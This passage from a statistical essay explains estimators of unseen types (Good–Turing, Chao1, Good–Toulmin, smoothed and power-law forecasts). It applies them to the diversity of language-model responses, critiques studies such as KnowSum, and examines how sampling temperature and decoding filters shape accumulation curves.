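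The estimate is far less reliable for small samples. With ten responses, it is 0 if none is a singleton and 1 if all are, and neither is believable as a literal probability. McCabe and Huang cite a proof that the worst-case mean squared error is at least about 0.608/n in large samples. If that held at n = 10, the typical error in the worst case would be at least about 0.25.

### A minimum for the number of types

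The statistician Anne Chao proposed the estimator now known as Chao1 in 1984. It uses only f1, f2 and D. Write f0 for the number of types that exist but have not appeared. In the Poisson approximation,

E[f0] = Σ e^(−λ), E[f1] = Σ λe^(−λ) and 2E[f2] = Σ λ²e^(−λ),

where each sum runs over all types. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that the square of the middle sum can't exceed the product of the other two. Therefore

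E[f0] ≥ E[f1]² / (2E[f2]).

Replacing the expected counts with the observed ones gives D + f1²/(2f2). For the invented sample, this is 250 + 14,400/80 = 430.

The inequality becomes an equality when every type has the same λ. Then f1/f2 would be 2/λ, so the observed ratio of 3 would give λ = 2/3, and dividing the 120 singletons by λ would give 180 unseen types. In reality some types are much rarer than others. Very rare types add to f0 but hardly at all to f2, so the formula gives a minimum.

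The minimum can be far below the true number of types. The invented model described earlier gives one response 90% of the time and spreads the other 10% evenly over a million rare ones. A thousand draws from it would contain about 100 singletons and almost certainly no doubletons, so f1²/(2f2) would be undefined. A common adjustment, f1(f1 − 1)/(2(f2 + 1)), would put the total at about 5,000 types, about 1/200 of the true number.

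Although the estimate is a minimum, its value from a single sample is still subject to chance and errors. With f2 = 30 instead of 40, the estimate would be 490, and with f2 = 50 it would be 394. Suppose that 20 of the 120 singletons are garbled copies of common responses. Counting them as the responses they copy leaves 230 types and 100 singletons and lowers the estimate from 430 to 355, so errors in 2% of the responses had raised it by about a fifth.

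### The next thousand responses

In the early 1940s, after two years of trapping butterflies in Malaya, the naturalist Alexander Corbet asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species he would catch in another two years (Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu, 2016, *Estimating the number of unseen species*). Corbet had caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times, and so on. Good and George Toulmin later improved on Fisher's answer. Their estimate alternately adds and subtracts these counts, 118 − 74 + 44 − 24 and so on, which gives 75 new species.

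For a further sample t times as large as the first, the Good–Toulmin formula is

f1 t − f2 t² + f3 t³ − f4 t⁴ + …

It follows from the same Poisson approximation. A type is absent from the first sample with probability e^(−λ) and appears in the second with probability 1 − e^(−tλ). The second probability has the power series tλ − t²λ²/2 + t³λ³/6 − …, and multiplying each term by e^(−λ) and summing over types turns that term into an expected frequency count.

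For another 1,000 responses, t = 1 and the invented sample gives 120 − 40 + 20 − 12 + 8 − 6 = 90 new types. This sum omits the 44 most common types, whose contributions also alternate in sign. Eriksson proves that at t = 1 the prediction plus D estimates the variance of the error. The estimated variance here is 90 + 250 = 340, which gives a standard deviation of about 18 and a 95% interval of 54 to 126.

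For another 2,000 responses, the same six terms give 240 − 160 + 160 − 192 + 256 − 384 = −80, which is impossible because the number of new types can't be negative. The common types, which we could ignore at t = 1, now make the estimate much worse, because a single type seen 14 times would subtract 2^14, or 16,384.

Orlitsky and colleagues point out that the formula remains unbiased beyond t = 1 under the Poisson approximation. Its errors would average out over many repeated samples, but the prediction from any one sample can still be absurd.

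### Smoothing the series

One repair is to stop the series early, but the estimate then depends on where it stops. At t = 2, the estimate is 240 new types after one term, 80 after two, 240 after three, 48 after four and 304 after five. These partial sums alternate above and below any sensible answer, so averaging over different stopping points cancels much of the error.

Smoothed Good–Toulmin estimators do this by choosing a probability distribution for the stopping point L and multiplying the kth term by the probability that L is at least k. Bradley Efron and Ronald Thisted derived one version in a different way in 1976, while estimating how many words Shakespeare knew. In their version, L is the number of successes in a fixed number of trials that each succeed with probability 1/(1 + t). Orlitsky and colleagues give a rule for the number of trials, which yields six when n = 1,000 and t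 = 2. The weights on the six terms are then 0.91, 0.65, 0.32, 0.10, 0.02 and 0.001, and the prediction is 151 new types.

They also prove how far ahead such a method can predict. They divide the error by nt, the largest possible number of new types, square it and take the average for the worst distribution. Always guessing nt/2 scores 1/4. Smoothed estimators score at most a constant times n^(−1/t), and no estimator can do better than a similar expression with a different constant in the exponent. For a fixed level of error, t can therefore grow only in proportion to log n. Doubling t at the same bound requires squaring the sample size, for example from 1,000 responses to a million.

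These guarantees concern worst cases, but smoothing can also fail on ordinary distributions. Eriksson simulated samples of about 1,000 draws and checked how often nominal 95% intervals around a smoothed estimate contained the true value. For words drawn at random from *Hamlet*, the intervals contained it 86% of the time when the further sample was twice as large as the original, but only 15% of the time when it was five times as large. For a Zipf distribution with an exponent of 1, coverage was 77% and 1%. The intervals did not account for bias, which smoothing introduces in exchange for stability. Eriksson also designed a new estimator to minimize a bound on the worst-case error. Its coverage stayed near 95% in these tests, but fell to 78% for 5,000 equally likely types when the further sample was five times as large.

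### Power-law tails and the Pitman–Yor process

Going further requires an assumption about types too rare to have left a trace. The usual one is a power law. As with the growth of vocabulary in a text, the share of types that are singletons provides an estimate of the exponent:

β ≈ f1/D,

or 120/250 = 0.48 for the invented sample. Corbet had already noticed that this ratio seemed constant over time. Eriksson recommends it for distant forecasts, and shows that it does at least as well as a more elaborate recent estimator of the exponent. The predicted number of new types is D[(1 + t)^β − 1]. For another 1,000 responses this comes to about 99, close to the Good–Toulmin figure of 90. For another 100,000 it predicts about 2,290 types in all.

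With 250 types, the standard error of f1/D is about 0.03. Moving β from 0.42 to 0.54 changes the first forecast from about 85 new types to 113, but the second from about 1,740 total types to 3,020. The standard error and both forecast ranges assume that the power law holds.

The other frequency counts provide a partial check on the power law. A power-law tail implies that f2/f1 is about (1 − β)/2, that f3/f2 is about (2 − β)/3, and so on. Starting from 120 singletons and β = 0.48, the expected counts are 120, 31, 16, 10, 7 and 5, while the sample has 120, 40, 20, 12, 8 and 6. The surplus of doubletons suggests that discovery is slowing a little faster than a power law predicts. But 40 is only about one and a half standard deviations above 31, so this sample isn't enough to rule out a power law.

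The Pitman–Yor process turns the same assumption into a full probability model. It has a discount parameter d, between 0 and 1, and a concentration parameter, written here as θ. Hashino and Tsukuda (2026), in *Estimating the Shannon Entropy Using the Pitman-Yor Process*, use its rule for the next draw. After n draws that have produced D types, the next one is new with probability

(θ + dD) / (n + θ),

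and it repeats a type already seen m times with probability (m − d)/(n + θ). Each known type gives up a little probability, d/(n + θ), to the types not yet seen. In a large sample θ hardly matters and the novelty rate approaches dD/n. This is the Heaps' law rate with β = d, so the discount parameter is a Heaps exponent. When d = 0, the number of types grows only as the logarithm of n.

Under the rule, each appearance of a type raises the observer's forecast that it will appear again, but if the responses are i.i.d., the type's actual probability doesn't change. The rule generates an exchangeable sequence, which matches what we would expect if every draw came from a fixed but unknown distribution that we learned about as we went along.

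Different pairs of parameters can give the same novelty rate for the next response but very different long-range forecasts. The current rate is 0.12 in all three rows below.

| d | θ | New types in the next 1,000 responses | Total types after another 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 136 | 86 | 862 |
| 0.40 | 23 | 96 | 1,870 |
| 0.48 | 0 | 99 | 2,290 |

Hashino and Tsukuda choose the parameters by minimizing a bound on the mismatch between the model and the true distribution. They state that their aim is to correct the bias in entropy estimates, not to identify the process that generated the data.

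### Why near forecasts agree and distant ones do not

The next table gives the number of new types each method predicts for the invented sample. The Chao1 column uses an extension of the estimator that treats the 180 unseen types as equally likely, so the expected number of new types is 180(1 − e^(−2t/3)).

| Further responses | Good–Toulmin | Smoothed, k = 6 | Chao1, equal rare types | Power law, β = 0.48 |
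|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 52 | 52 | 51 | 54 |
| 1,000 | 90 | 92 | 88 | 99 |
| 2,000 | −80 | 151 | 133 | 174 |
| 100,000 | −5.9 trillion | 372 | 180 | 2,041 |

For small t, the Good–Toulmin and Chao1 forecasts both begin with 120t − 40t², and the power law begins with 120t − 31t². The leading term is the Good–Turing novelty rate multiplied by the number of further draws, and the sample determines it to within about 25%. Because the forecasts share this term, they differ little until the later terms matter.

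Forecasts far beyond the sample depend on types so rare that the sample contains little evidence of them. Suppose there are a thousand types with a probability of 1 in 50,000 each. In the first 1,000 responses they would produce about 20 singletons and probably no doubletons. We could not tell from a count of 120 singletons whether it included those 20. But the same thousand types would add about 850 new ones in the next 100,000 responses, more than the smoothed and Chao1 estimates combined. The Chao1 total stays at 430 however long sampling continues, because it is a lower bound on the number of types. The power-law forecast keeps growing because we assumed continued growth when we chose that curve.

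### KnowSum: how many theorems can a model name?

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, applied a smoothed estimator to language models. Their method, KnowSum, queries a model many times, discards invalid answers, merges different names for the same thing, counts how often each item appears, and estimates how many new items would appear in a sample 100 times as large.

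In the main experiment, each of nine models received requests for 20 mathematical theorems at a temperature of 1, with 30,000 queries planned per model. The prompt encouraged the models to include rare theorems. An answer was valid if it matched a page on Wikipedia, MathSciNet or ProofWiki, and two answers counted as the same theorem if they matched the same page. The totals below include only items with "theorem" in the name. The column of valid names also includes laws, lemmas and similar results. Its values are the count of each model's most frequent answer divided by that answer's published share.

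| Model | Valid names, approx. | Theorems seen | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 70B | 488,000 | 1,432 | 1,706 |
| LLaMA 3B | 429,000 | 1,035 | 1,331 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 545,000 | 868 | 1,064 |
| Mistral 7B | 17,000 | 753 | 1,194 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 536,000 | 702 | 1,189 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 95,000 | 444 | 1,162 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 570,000 | 148 | 241 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 92,000 | 120 | 201 |
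| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 461,000 | 100 | 515 |

Including the unseen theorems changes the ranking. ChatGPT-3.5 drops from third to sixth and falls behind ChatGPT-4o. Li and colleagues find this plausible because they assume the newer model had more training data. Gemini 1.5 Flash moves from last to seventh.

They tested the estimator by using a half, a third or a quarter of the queries to predict how many new theorems the rest contained. The predictions closely matched the actual counts across 100 random splits. This is good evidence for forecasts up to three times the sample, but the published totals extrapolate to 100 times the sample.

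The theory doesn't justify extrapolating that far. The proven range is proportional to log n, with an unspecified constant, and the natural logarithm of the sample size is between 10 and 13 for these models. Even if that range reached t = 100, the bound would be uninformative, because n^(−1/t) is about 0.9 there for all nine models, while the trivial guess scores 0.25. A smoothed estimate could still be accurate for a particular model, especially one that has nearly run out of theorems, but success at three times the sample can't establish that.

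Li and colleagues chose t = 100 because their estimates stopped growing at around t = 80. This leveling off is a property of the formula. With k fixed at 6, the smoothed estimate of new types approaches

6f1 − 15f2 + 20f3 − 15f4 + 6f5 − f6

as t grows, whatever the data. For the invented sample, the estimated total is 622 types at t = 100 and can never pass 632. With k = 4 it would level off at 558. They do report that their theorem totals changed little with k, which they chose by cross-validation from 6, 8 and 10, but stability across three similar settings doesn't mean that the number of theorems has a limit there.

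Some of the published totals also contradict each other. Mistral's estimated total is 1,276 for diseases but 1,723 for anatomical diseases, which are a subset of them. DeepSeek-V3's is 241 for theorems but only 203 for theorems, laws and related results together, and Gemini's totals for the same two categories are 515 and 478. These contradictions are possible because the estimator is a weighted sum with alternating signs. Eriksson shows that, for all estimators of this form, the estimates for separate groups of types add up to the estimate for all of them. If the same k applies to both disease counts, the non-anatomical diseases must therefore contribute about −817 unseen items to Mistral's total. Errors of several hundred are large enough to reverse many of the rankings.

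The samples differed in size too. Extrapolating to a hundred times the sample means about 1.7 million further names for Mistral and 57 million for DeepSeek-V3, so the column of totals compares the models at very different sample sizes. The 20 names in one list are also not independent draws.

The totals are better described as estimates of what a model would eventually list under one prompt and one set of sampling settings. Li and colleagues interpret them more broadly, as the knowledge inside each model. Gemini 1.5 Flash named the Pythagorean theorem 30,000 times and only 100 theorems in all, which is evidence of how it answers this prompt but very little evidence of whether it could state another theorem if asked about it. In Li and colleagues' sensitivity tests, clearer instructions raised both the observed and the estimated totals, although clearer wording could not have added to what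 the models knew.

### KnowSum as a measure of diversity

In a separate experiment that more closely resembles repeated creative requests, Li and colleagues asked each model 1,000 times for a real or imagined application of language models, and 1,000 times for the job a language model might dream of having. Each query produced one response, so the draws were much closer to i.i.d. than the lists of theorems were. Li and colleagues converted the responses into vectors and merged those within a threshold distance of each other. The threshold was the median distance from a response to its tenth-nearest neighbor, pooled over all the models, so adding or removing a model could change every other model's count.

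| Model | Applications, seen | Applications, estimated | Dream jobs, seen | Dream jobs, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 696 | 3,013 | 133 | 543 |
| Mistral 7B | 658 | 3,155 | 233 | 1,093 |
| LLaMA 70B | 437 | 1,918 | 344 | 1,487 |
| LLaMA 3B | 428 | 1,926 | 770 | 3,386 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 421 | 1,840 | 507 | 2,094 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 322 | 1,339 | 131 | 560 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 165 | 714 | 409 | 1,680 |
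| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 21 | 37 | 3 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17 | 48 | 7 | 10 |

The observed counts alone differ widely between models. A thousand responses from Gemini contained three distinct dream jobs, while a thousand from LLaMA 3B contained 770. The ranking of the models also depends heavily on the prompt, which is a reason not to give a model a single diversity score. Claude had the most applications but one of the lower counts of dream jobs, and ChatGPT-4o had half as many applications as ChatGPT-3.5 but three times as many dream jobs.

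The estimates add less information than they seem to. For the seven models with more than a few dozen types, the observed count is between 21% and 24% of the estimated total on both prompts. Li and colleagues suggest that language models share a tendency to express only a modest part of their potential. But the formula itself could produce much of this regularity, since they used k = 6 and t = 100 throughout. Under an exact power law with β = 0.73, for instance, the formula would give a share of 23%, whereas the true share would be 3%, because a further sample 100 times as large would raise the number of types about 29-fold. The agreement between models could mean that their first few frequency counts follow a similar pattern, and it is weak evidence about how many types any of them has yet to produce.

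### Counting meanings in ten responses

Other researchers use far fewer responses, about ten per question, to detect wrong answers. They assume that a model is more likely to be wrong when its responses vary in meaning. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) define semantic alphabet size as the number of distinct meanings a model could produce for a prompt. They treat two responses as having the same meaning if a language-inference model labels each as implying the other.

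Their starting point divides the observed number of classes by the Good–Turing estimate of the probability already covered:

D / (1 − f1/n).

For the ten joke responses tabulated earlier, this raises the count from 7 to 14 for strings, from 5 to about 7 for jokes and from 4 to 5 for families. The formula assumes that the unseen share of the types equals the unseen share of the probability. Unseen types are usually rarer than those already seen, so the formula tends to underestimate the total. For the invented sample of 1,000 it gives 284, well below Chao1's minimum of 430. When every response is a singleton, the formula divides by zero and gives no estimate.

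McCabe and colleagues therefore combine it with a second estimate that doesn't require firmly deciding which responses match. They link every pair of responses with a weight that reflects how strongly each implies the other, then compute the eigenvalues of the network's normalized Laplacian matrix. If the responses fell into three groups with no links between them, three eigenvalues would be zero. Summing 1 − eigenvalue over all eigenvalues below 1 gives a count that also works when the groups are not clearly separated. Their hybrid takes the larger of the two estimates, or the second alone if all responses are singletons.

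They tested this mainly by estimating entropy. The usual method computes entropy from the observed frequencies, and its estimates are too low because it gives unseen meanings no probability. Across five models and four sets of questions, its mean squared error at n = 10 ranged from 0.09 to 2.04. Correcting with the hybrid alphabet size reduced the range to between 0.06 and 0.83, and gave the lowest error of the three methods they compared in all 20 combinations of model and question set. The error fell most on questions with many possible answers. For Mistral on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, it fell from 2.04 to 0.73. They measured these errors against the entropy of 100 responses, weighted by the probabilities the model assigned to them, but this benchmark can also miss rare meanings.

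McCabe and colleagues had GPT-4-turbo generate questions with several correct answers, such as naming a piece by Beethoven. A person removed duplicates and questions with only one correct answer, leaving 131, then sorted 100 GPT-4o-mini responses to each by meaning. The number of different answers GPT-4o-mini gave had little correlation with the number of correct answers. An estimate of alphabet size therefore describes the model's habits on a question more than how many correct answers the question has, which is relevant to creative prompts.

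In *Mind the Unseen Mass*, Pan, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured errors in the alphabet size itself. Their estimator, SHADE, combines a modified Good–Turing estimate with another summary of the same kind of network, and gives more weight to the larger of the two when coverage is low. They drew 100 responses per question, used the number of meanings among them as the reference, and estimated that number from smaller subsets. The table gives the average absolute error in the number of meanings.

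| Method | n = 5 | n = 10 | n = 25 | n = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed count | 4.18 | 3.65 | 2.66 | 1.54 |
| Good–Turing | 3.66 | 3.30 | 2.50 | 1.43 |
| Hybrid of McCabe and colleagues | 3.52 | 3.06 | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| SHADE | 2.86 | 3.01 | 2.05 | 1.14 |

SHADE has the lowest error throughout, although its lead over the hybrid almost disappears at n = 10. Extra responses help more than a better formula, since the plain count from 25 responses has a smaller error than any of the estimates from ten. The choice of reference exaggerates this advantage somewhat. The reference is the count from 100 responses, so the plain count must match it at n = 100, even if many meanings are still missing. An estimator that correctly predicted meanings beyond the hundredth response would look worse in this test. More accurate counts didn't always help to detect wrong answers. At n = 10, plain entropy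 detected them slightly better than SHADE.

McCabe and Huang estimate the missing mass by starting with a trial value m for the novelty rate and an estimate of the number of unseen types. Their method multiplies the observed frequencies by 1 − m, divides m equally among the unseen types, and calculates the novelty rate that this reconstructed distribution would imply after n draws. It then adjusts m until it equals the implied rate. The estimate no longer depends only on singletons, so it can be below 1 even when ten responses are all different.

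In simulations with ten draws from 72 distributions, this method gave the lowest average error in entropy for all eight families of distributions when there were more types than draws. For Zipf distributions with an exponent of 1, the root-mean-square error was 0.60, compared with 1.10 for the observed frequencies and 0.68 for a standard correction based on Good–Turing. With an exponent of 1.5, where a few types dominate, this method and the standard correction had nearly the same error (0.56 and 0.57).

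## What sampling temperature does to the curve

Repeating a request at T = 1.2 instead of T = 0.7 samples from a different distribution, but the responses are still i.i.d. The estimators therefore work as before, although their results apply only to the temperature used.

Responses pooled from several temperatures are still independent but no longer identically distributed. Pooling can be useful. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) studies how to divide a fixed number of samples among temperatures, and shows that a small set of candidate temperatures does nearly as well as choosing temperatures freely. But the accumulation curve of a pooled sample depends on which temperature came first. Shuffling the responses makes them exchangeable, though the shuffled curve doesn't describe the model at any single temperature.

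### One choice from a power law

The effect of temperature is easiest to calculate when each response is a single choice from a list. Suppose the option of rank r has probability proportional to r^(−α) at T = 1. Raising each probability to the power 1/T gives r^(−α/T), which is another power law. The Zipf exponent changes from α to α/T, and since β is the inverse of the Zipf exponent,

β = T/α, as long as T is below α.

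The table works this out for α = 1.5. The last two columns assume that the list stops after 1,000 options.

| T | α/T | β | Types after 1,000 draws | Types after 10,000 draws | Types after 10,000 draws, 1,000 options | Slope at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.14 | 0.47 | 34 | 100 | 98 | 0.46 |
| 1.0 | 1.50 | 0.67 | 141 | 655 | 421 | 0.48 |
| 1.2 | 1.25 | 0.80 | 340 | 2,150 | 690 | 0.37 |

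With an unlimited number of options, raising the temperature from T = 0.7 to T = 1.2 multiplies the number of types after 1,000 draws by ten. With 1,000 options, T = 1.2 still gives the most types after 10,000 draws, but its curve has the lowest slope at that point because more than two thirds of the options have already appeared. Comparing only the slopes at the end of the curves would therefore make T = 1.2 look like the least diverse setting.

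At T = 1.5 the Zipf exponent reaches 1, where the derivation for an endless list no longer holds. *Zipf's Law Leads to Heaps' Law* (Lü, Zhang and Zhou, 2010) examines growing collections on both sides of this boundary. For exponents below 1, the number of types eventually grows in proportion to the sample size, so β is 1. In samples of realistic size the change is gradual, which is why the slope was only 0.91 in the earlier example with a Zipf exponent of 1.

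The same example shows why pooling samples from different temperatures is a problem. If someone draws 500 times from the endless list at T = 0.7 and then switches to T = 1.2, the novelty rate jumps from about 0.02 to about 0.42 and the curve steepens. In the opposite order, the curve would rise steeply and then nearly flatten. The Good–Turing estimate for the pooled sample is the same in either order. It estimates the novelty rate for a next call whose temperature is chosen at random, with equal probability, from the two.

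### Next-token probabilities

A power law approximates a model's next-token probabilities fairly well. Narashiman, Venkatramanan and Seshadri (2026), in *The Geometry of Language Model Logits*, examined ten open models as they read passages from ten books. A model gives each token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Over the 2,000 highest-ranked tokens, the logits fell in nearly a straight line against the logarithm of rank, which means the probabilities followed a power law. Each model's average α was between 1.41 and 1.70, so the 1.5 in the table is realistic. The paper also derives the change from α to α/T.

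The fits have an R² of about 0.99, but sorted random numbers from a normal distribution fit just as well. The slope is better evidence that the models have learned something, since it was only about 0.2 in two models before training.

The fit is worse at both ends of the ranking. *A Model-Driven Lossless Compression Algorithm Resistant to Mismatch* (2026) reports that when Llama 3.1 is given snippets of *Hamlet*, probability often drops sharply after the most probable tokens. The middle of the ranking follows a power law with α around 1.8, and beyond rank 100,000 the probabilities quickly fall to almost zero. A large gap at the top can keep variety low even at high temperatures. If the leading token is 10,000 times as probable as the next one at T = 1, it is still 100 times as probable at T = 2.

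Where there is no such gap, high temperatures move much of the probability to tokens that rarely make sense. If token probabilities follow a power law with exponent α = 1.5 over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the tokens ranked below the top 1,000 have 2% of the probability at T = 1, 34% at T = 1.5 and 66% at T = 2. These tokens would have a somewhat smaller share in a real model if its tail falls off faster than a power law.

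### Why whole responses behave differently

The rule β = T/α doesn't carry over to responses of several tokens, even if the probabilities of whole responses follow a power law at T = 1. The model rescales its probabilities separately at each token. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) writes out the result. A response x with probability p(x) at T = 1 has probability

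p(x)^(1/T) / (Z₁ Z₂ … Z_L)

at temperature T, where L is its length and each Z is the sum that makes the probabilities at that step add up to 1. If the product of the Zs were the same for every response, temperature would change the whole distribution just as it changes a single choice. But each Z depends on the tokens already chosen. Below T = 1, it is close to 1 where the model is nearly certain and smaller where several tokens are plausible. Dividing by the Zs therefore favors responses that pass through uncertain steps.

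*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) gives an example with two-token responses. Rescaled to add up to 1, the probabilities are 0.44 for "ab" and 0.28 each for "ba" and "bb". Lowering the temperature to 0.5 reduces the share of "ab" to 39%, whereas squaring the probabilities of whole responses would raise it to 56%. The share falls because temperature applies to each token separately. The first token is "b" with probability 0.56, and squaring at that step makes "b" even more likely, although its probability is then split between two endings.

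At T = 0.25, "ab" has a share of 29% and the other two have 35% each, so the response that was most common is now the least common. At T = 0 it never appears. No change of exponent can describe this, because the order of the types has changed.

### Measurements on repeated responses

*Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations*, the word-association study described earlier, shows how the number of distinct answers changes with temperature. The table gives the average number of distinct first answers to a cue word in 100 requests. A group of 100 people gave an average of 38.4 distinct first answers per cue word.

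| Model | T = 0.3 | T = 1.0 | T = 1.5 | T = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 2.9 | 14.5 | 24.6 | 33.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5 | 6.8 | 16.5 | 27.5 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.6 |

Temperature has a smaller effect here than the one-step rule predicts. A power law with α = 1.93 would give Mistral's 14.5 distinct answers at T = 1. Changing the exponent to α/T would then give 1.8 answers at T = 0.3 and 48 at T = 1.5, but the observed counts are 2.9 and 24.6. Part of the difference could come from averaging over 490 cues, some of which have many plausible answers and others only one. Qwen's number of distinct answers hardly changes with temperature, as we would expect if its leading answer is usually much more probable than the rest.

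The extra answers are also less like human ones. *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* scores each answer by how often people give it for the same cue, relative to their other answers. Mistral's average score fell from 1.50 at T = 1 to 0.63 at T = 2. Across all cues, Mistral produced 9,749 distinct answers at T = 2, more than the 9,175 from people, even though it gave fewer per cue.

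For longer responses, a higher temperature may add very little diversity. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) sorted 990 generated ideas into categories. Raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.5 increased the number of categories from 22 to 23 and the number of combinations from 89 to 97. The same number of ideas from people covered 28 categories and 209 combinations. At T = 2.0 the output was often too garbled to classify. Users can't change the temperature of gpt-5.6-sol, a newer reasoning model in the study.

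Changing the language a model thinks in can affect output diversity as much as a large change in temperature. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) compared sets of 15 samples and found that thinking in a mixture of languages at T = 1.0 gave about as much diversity as thinking in English at T = 2.0.

An accumulation curve counts garbled responses as new types, so at high temperatures it is safer to count only valid ones. Le Bronnec and Yokota do this for five tasks in *Evaluating Multiple LLM Generations with Validated Task Coverage* (2026). In molecule design, for example, a response counts only if the molecule meets the requested specifications, and two molecules with the same core structure count as one type. They average the count over all subsets of k responses, so the expected curve does not depend on the order of the sample. They tested 24 combinations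 of model, temperature (0.6, 1.0 or 1.2) and thinking mode. In four of the five tasks, the combination that did best after one attempt was no longer the best after all 5 to 20 attempts.

Raising the temperature too far can lower a curve of valid types. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) sampled solutions to programming problems at 12 temperatures between 0.6 and 3.0. The share of problems solved at least once in 100 attempts peaked at 91.0% at T = 2.6 and dropped steeply near 3.0. Correct solutions at the peak were still structurally similar, with an average distance of 0.175 on a normalized scale. A version of the model fine-tuned to reduce repetition averaged 0.264, higher than the original model reached at any temperature.

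### Long texts from a single token

Researchers have also fitted Zipf's and Heaps' laws to single long texts. Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii (2017) trained a recurrent network on Shakespeare one character at a time (*Do Neural Nets Learn Statistical Laws behind Natural Language?*). The Heaps exponent of its output was slightly larger than the original text's 0.773. *Natural Language Statistical Features of LSTM-generated Texts* (2018) varied the temperature of a similar network and found that the Zipf exponent fell as the temperature rose, as it does in the one-step rule.

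*Zipf's and Heaps' Laws for Tokens and LLM-generated Texts* (Mikhaylovskiy, 2025) is a much larger study, covering 11 models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters from the Qwen 2.5, Llama 3, Granite 3.1 and Mixtral families. Each model generated 40 to 50 texts at temperatures from 0.4 up to 1.5 or 2.5, in steps of 0.1, with no top-k or top-p filter. Each text started from one random token and continued for at least 24,000 tokens. The study counts distinct tokens rather than words because the gibberish that models produce at high temperatures has no clear word boundaries.

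At low temperatures, the texts soon degenerated and new tokens stopped appearing. At somewhat higher temperatures, a text could recover, add some new tokens and degenerate again. Most of the curves were so far from a power law that Mikhaylovskiy considered an exponent meaningless and used a simpler ratio, R. R is the number of token types that first appear in the second half of a text divided by the number that first appear in the first half. Long human-written works in five languages had an average R of 0.17.

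Mikhaylovskiy also measured how far the frequencies departed from a fitted Zipf curve. The table gives the temperatures at which the base models, which have no instruction tuning, came closest to a power law in frequency and the temperatures at which their R was highest.

| Base models | Highest R | Compared with human texts | Best fit to Zipf's law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, Granite, Llama 1B | T = 1 | similar | T = 1.0 to 1.2 |
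| Llama 3B, 8B and 70B | T ≈ 2 | lower | T = 1.3 to 1.5 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | T = 1 | much higher | T = 1.0 to 1.2 |

Power laws therefore describe these texts only in a narrow range of temperatures. The range depends on the model family but showed no clear relation to model size. For the larger Llama models, R and the Zipf fit give different temperatures.

Instruction tuning usually moved the best temperature upward. The shift was small for the Granite and Mixtral models and much larger for Qwen, whose peak in R also became lower and less distinct. In Llama 3B, the peak in R moved to a lower temperature. Mikhaylovskiy attributes the general upward shift to narrower probability distributions after tuning, which would take a higher temperature to flatten again.

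The paper's conclusion that prompting makes no significant difference holds only for the Zipf fit. When smaller models continued a 2,000-token passage from *Tom Sawyer*, which already contained many of the common tokens, the peaks in R generally moved to higher temperatures. Some models produced no new tokens at low temperatures.

The human figures show that a single power law can't fit a whole text. Under a power law with exponent β, the second half of a text adds R = 2^β − 1 times as many new types as the first. Mikhaylovskiy's fitted exponent for tokens in human texts is 0.80, which implies an R of 0.74. The actual R is 0.17, which implies an exponent of only 0.23 over the second half.

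The low human value also makes the comparison with models uncertain, because the slope depends on length. In the quadratic fit for *War and Peace* described earlier, the slope is about 0.60 at 17,000 words, which would give an R of about 0.52. Mikhaylovskiy doesn't say whether the human works were as long as the generated texts. If they were complete books, the rate of new tokens in a generated text with the same R has fallen much earlier than it would in a human text.

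The fall in R at high temperatures also needs an explanation. If a model chose uniformly from 100,000 tokens, R for a text of 24,000 tokens would be about 0.89. But Mikhaylovskiy reports that the gibberish mostly repeats tokens already used. One possible cause is that the study counted tokens with a different tokenizer from the ones the models used. This tokenizer may have split unusual strings into short, common fragments.

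Mikhaylovskiy interprets the narrow range as a phase transition, in which text passes from an ordered state to a disordered one through a critical point where power laws appear. The comparison with physics is loose. *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages* (2024) also reports a transition, but notes that temperature in a language model acts on each token given the earlier ones, whereas in physics it acts on whole states. *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages* (2026) applied temperature to a synthetic language with exactly known probabilities and found power-law correlations without an apparent critical temperature. A simpler explanation for the results near T = 1 is that developers train base models to reproduce the probabilities of human text at exactly that setting.

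Each curve in these experiments follows a single text, so none of them measures how quickly a model runs out of new responses to a prompt. Within a text, every token depends on the ones before it, and a repetition can continue for thousands of tokens. A model could write 50 very different texts that each repeat themselves, or 50 copies of one varied text. An exponent or a best temperature estimated from these texts therefore can't be applied to responses sampled repeatedly from the same prompt.

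### Filters that cut off the tail

Most people use models with a filter, which Mikhaylovskiy deliberately left out of the experiments. Besides top-p, common filters include top-k, which keeps the k most probable tokens, and min-p, which keeps tokens with at least a certain fraction of the top token's probability. According to *A Tale of Tails* (2024), a low temperature narrows the tail of a Zipf distribution, while top-p or top-k removes everything beyond some rank.

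The next table shows how many tokens remain at one step when α = 1.5, the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and the software applies the temperature before the filter.

| Filter | T = 0.7 | T = 1.0 | T = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 5 | 55 | 1,065 |
| Top-k, k = 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Min-p, fraction 0.05 | 4 | 7 | 10 |

For single-token responses, these numbers are the most types the curve can reach. With top-p at T = 1, about 49 of the 55 possible types appear in the first 1,000 draws, and all 55 have almost certainly appeared by 10,000. Without the filter, there would be about 138 types after 1,000 draws and 620 after 10,000. A power law fitted to the early part of the filtered curve would soon badly overestimate the number of types. The Good–Turing estimate of the probability of a new response would correctly fall toward zero, but it would give no information about the tokens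 the filter removed.

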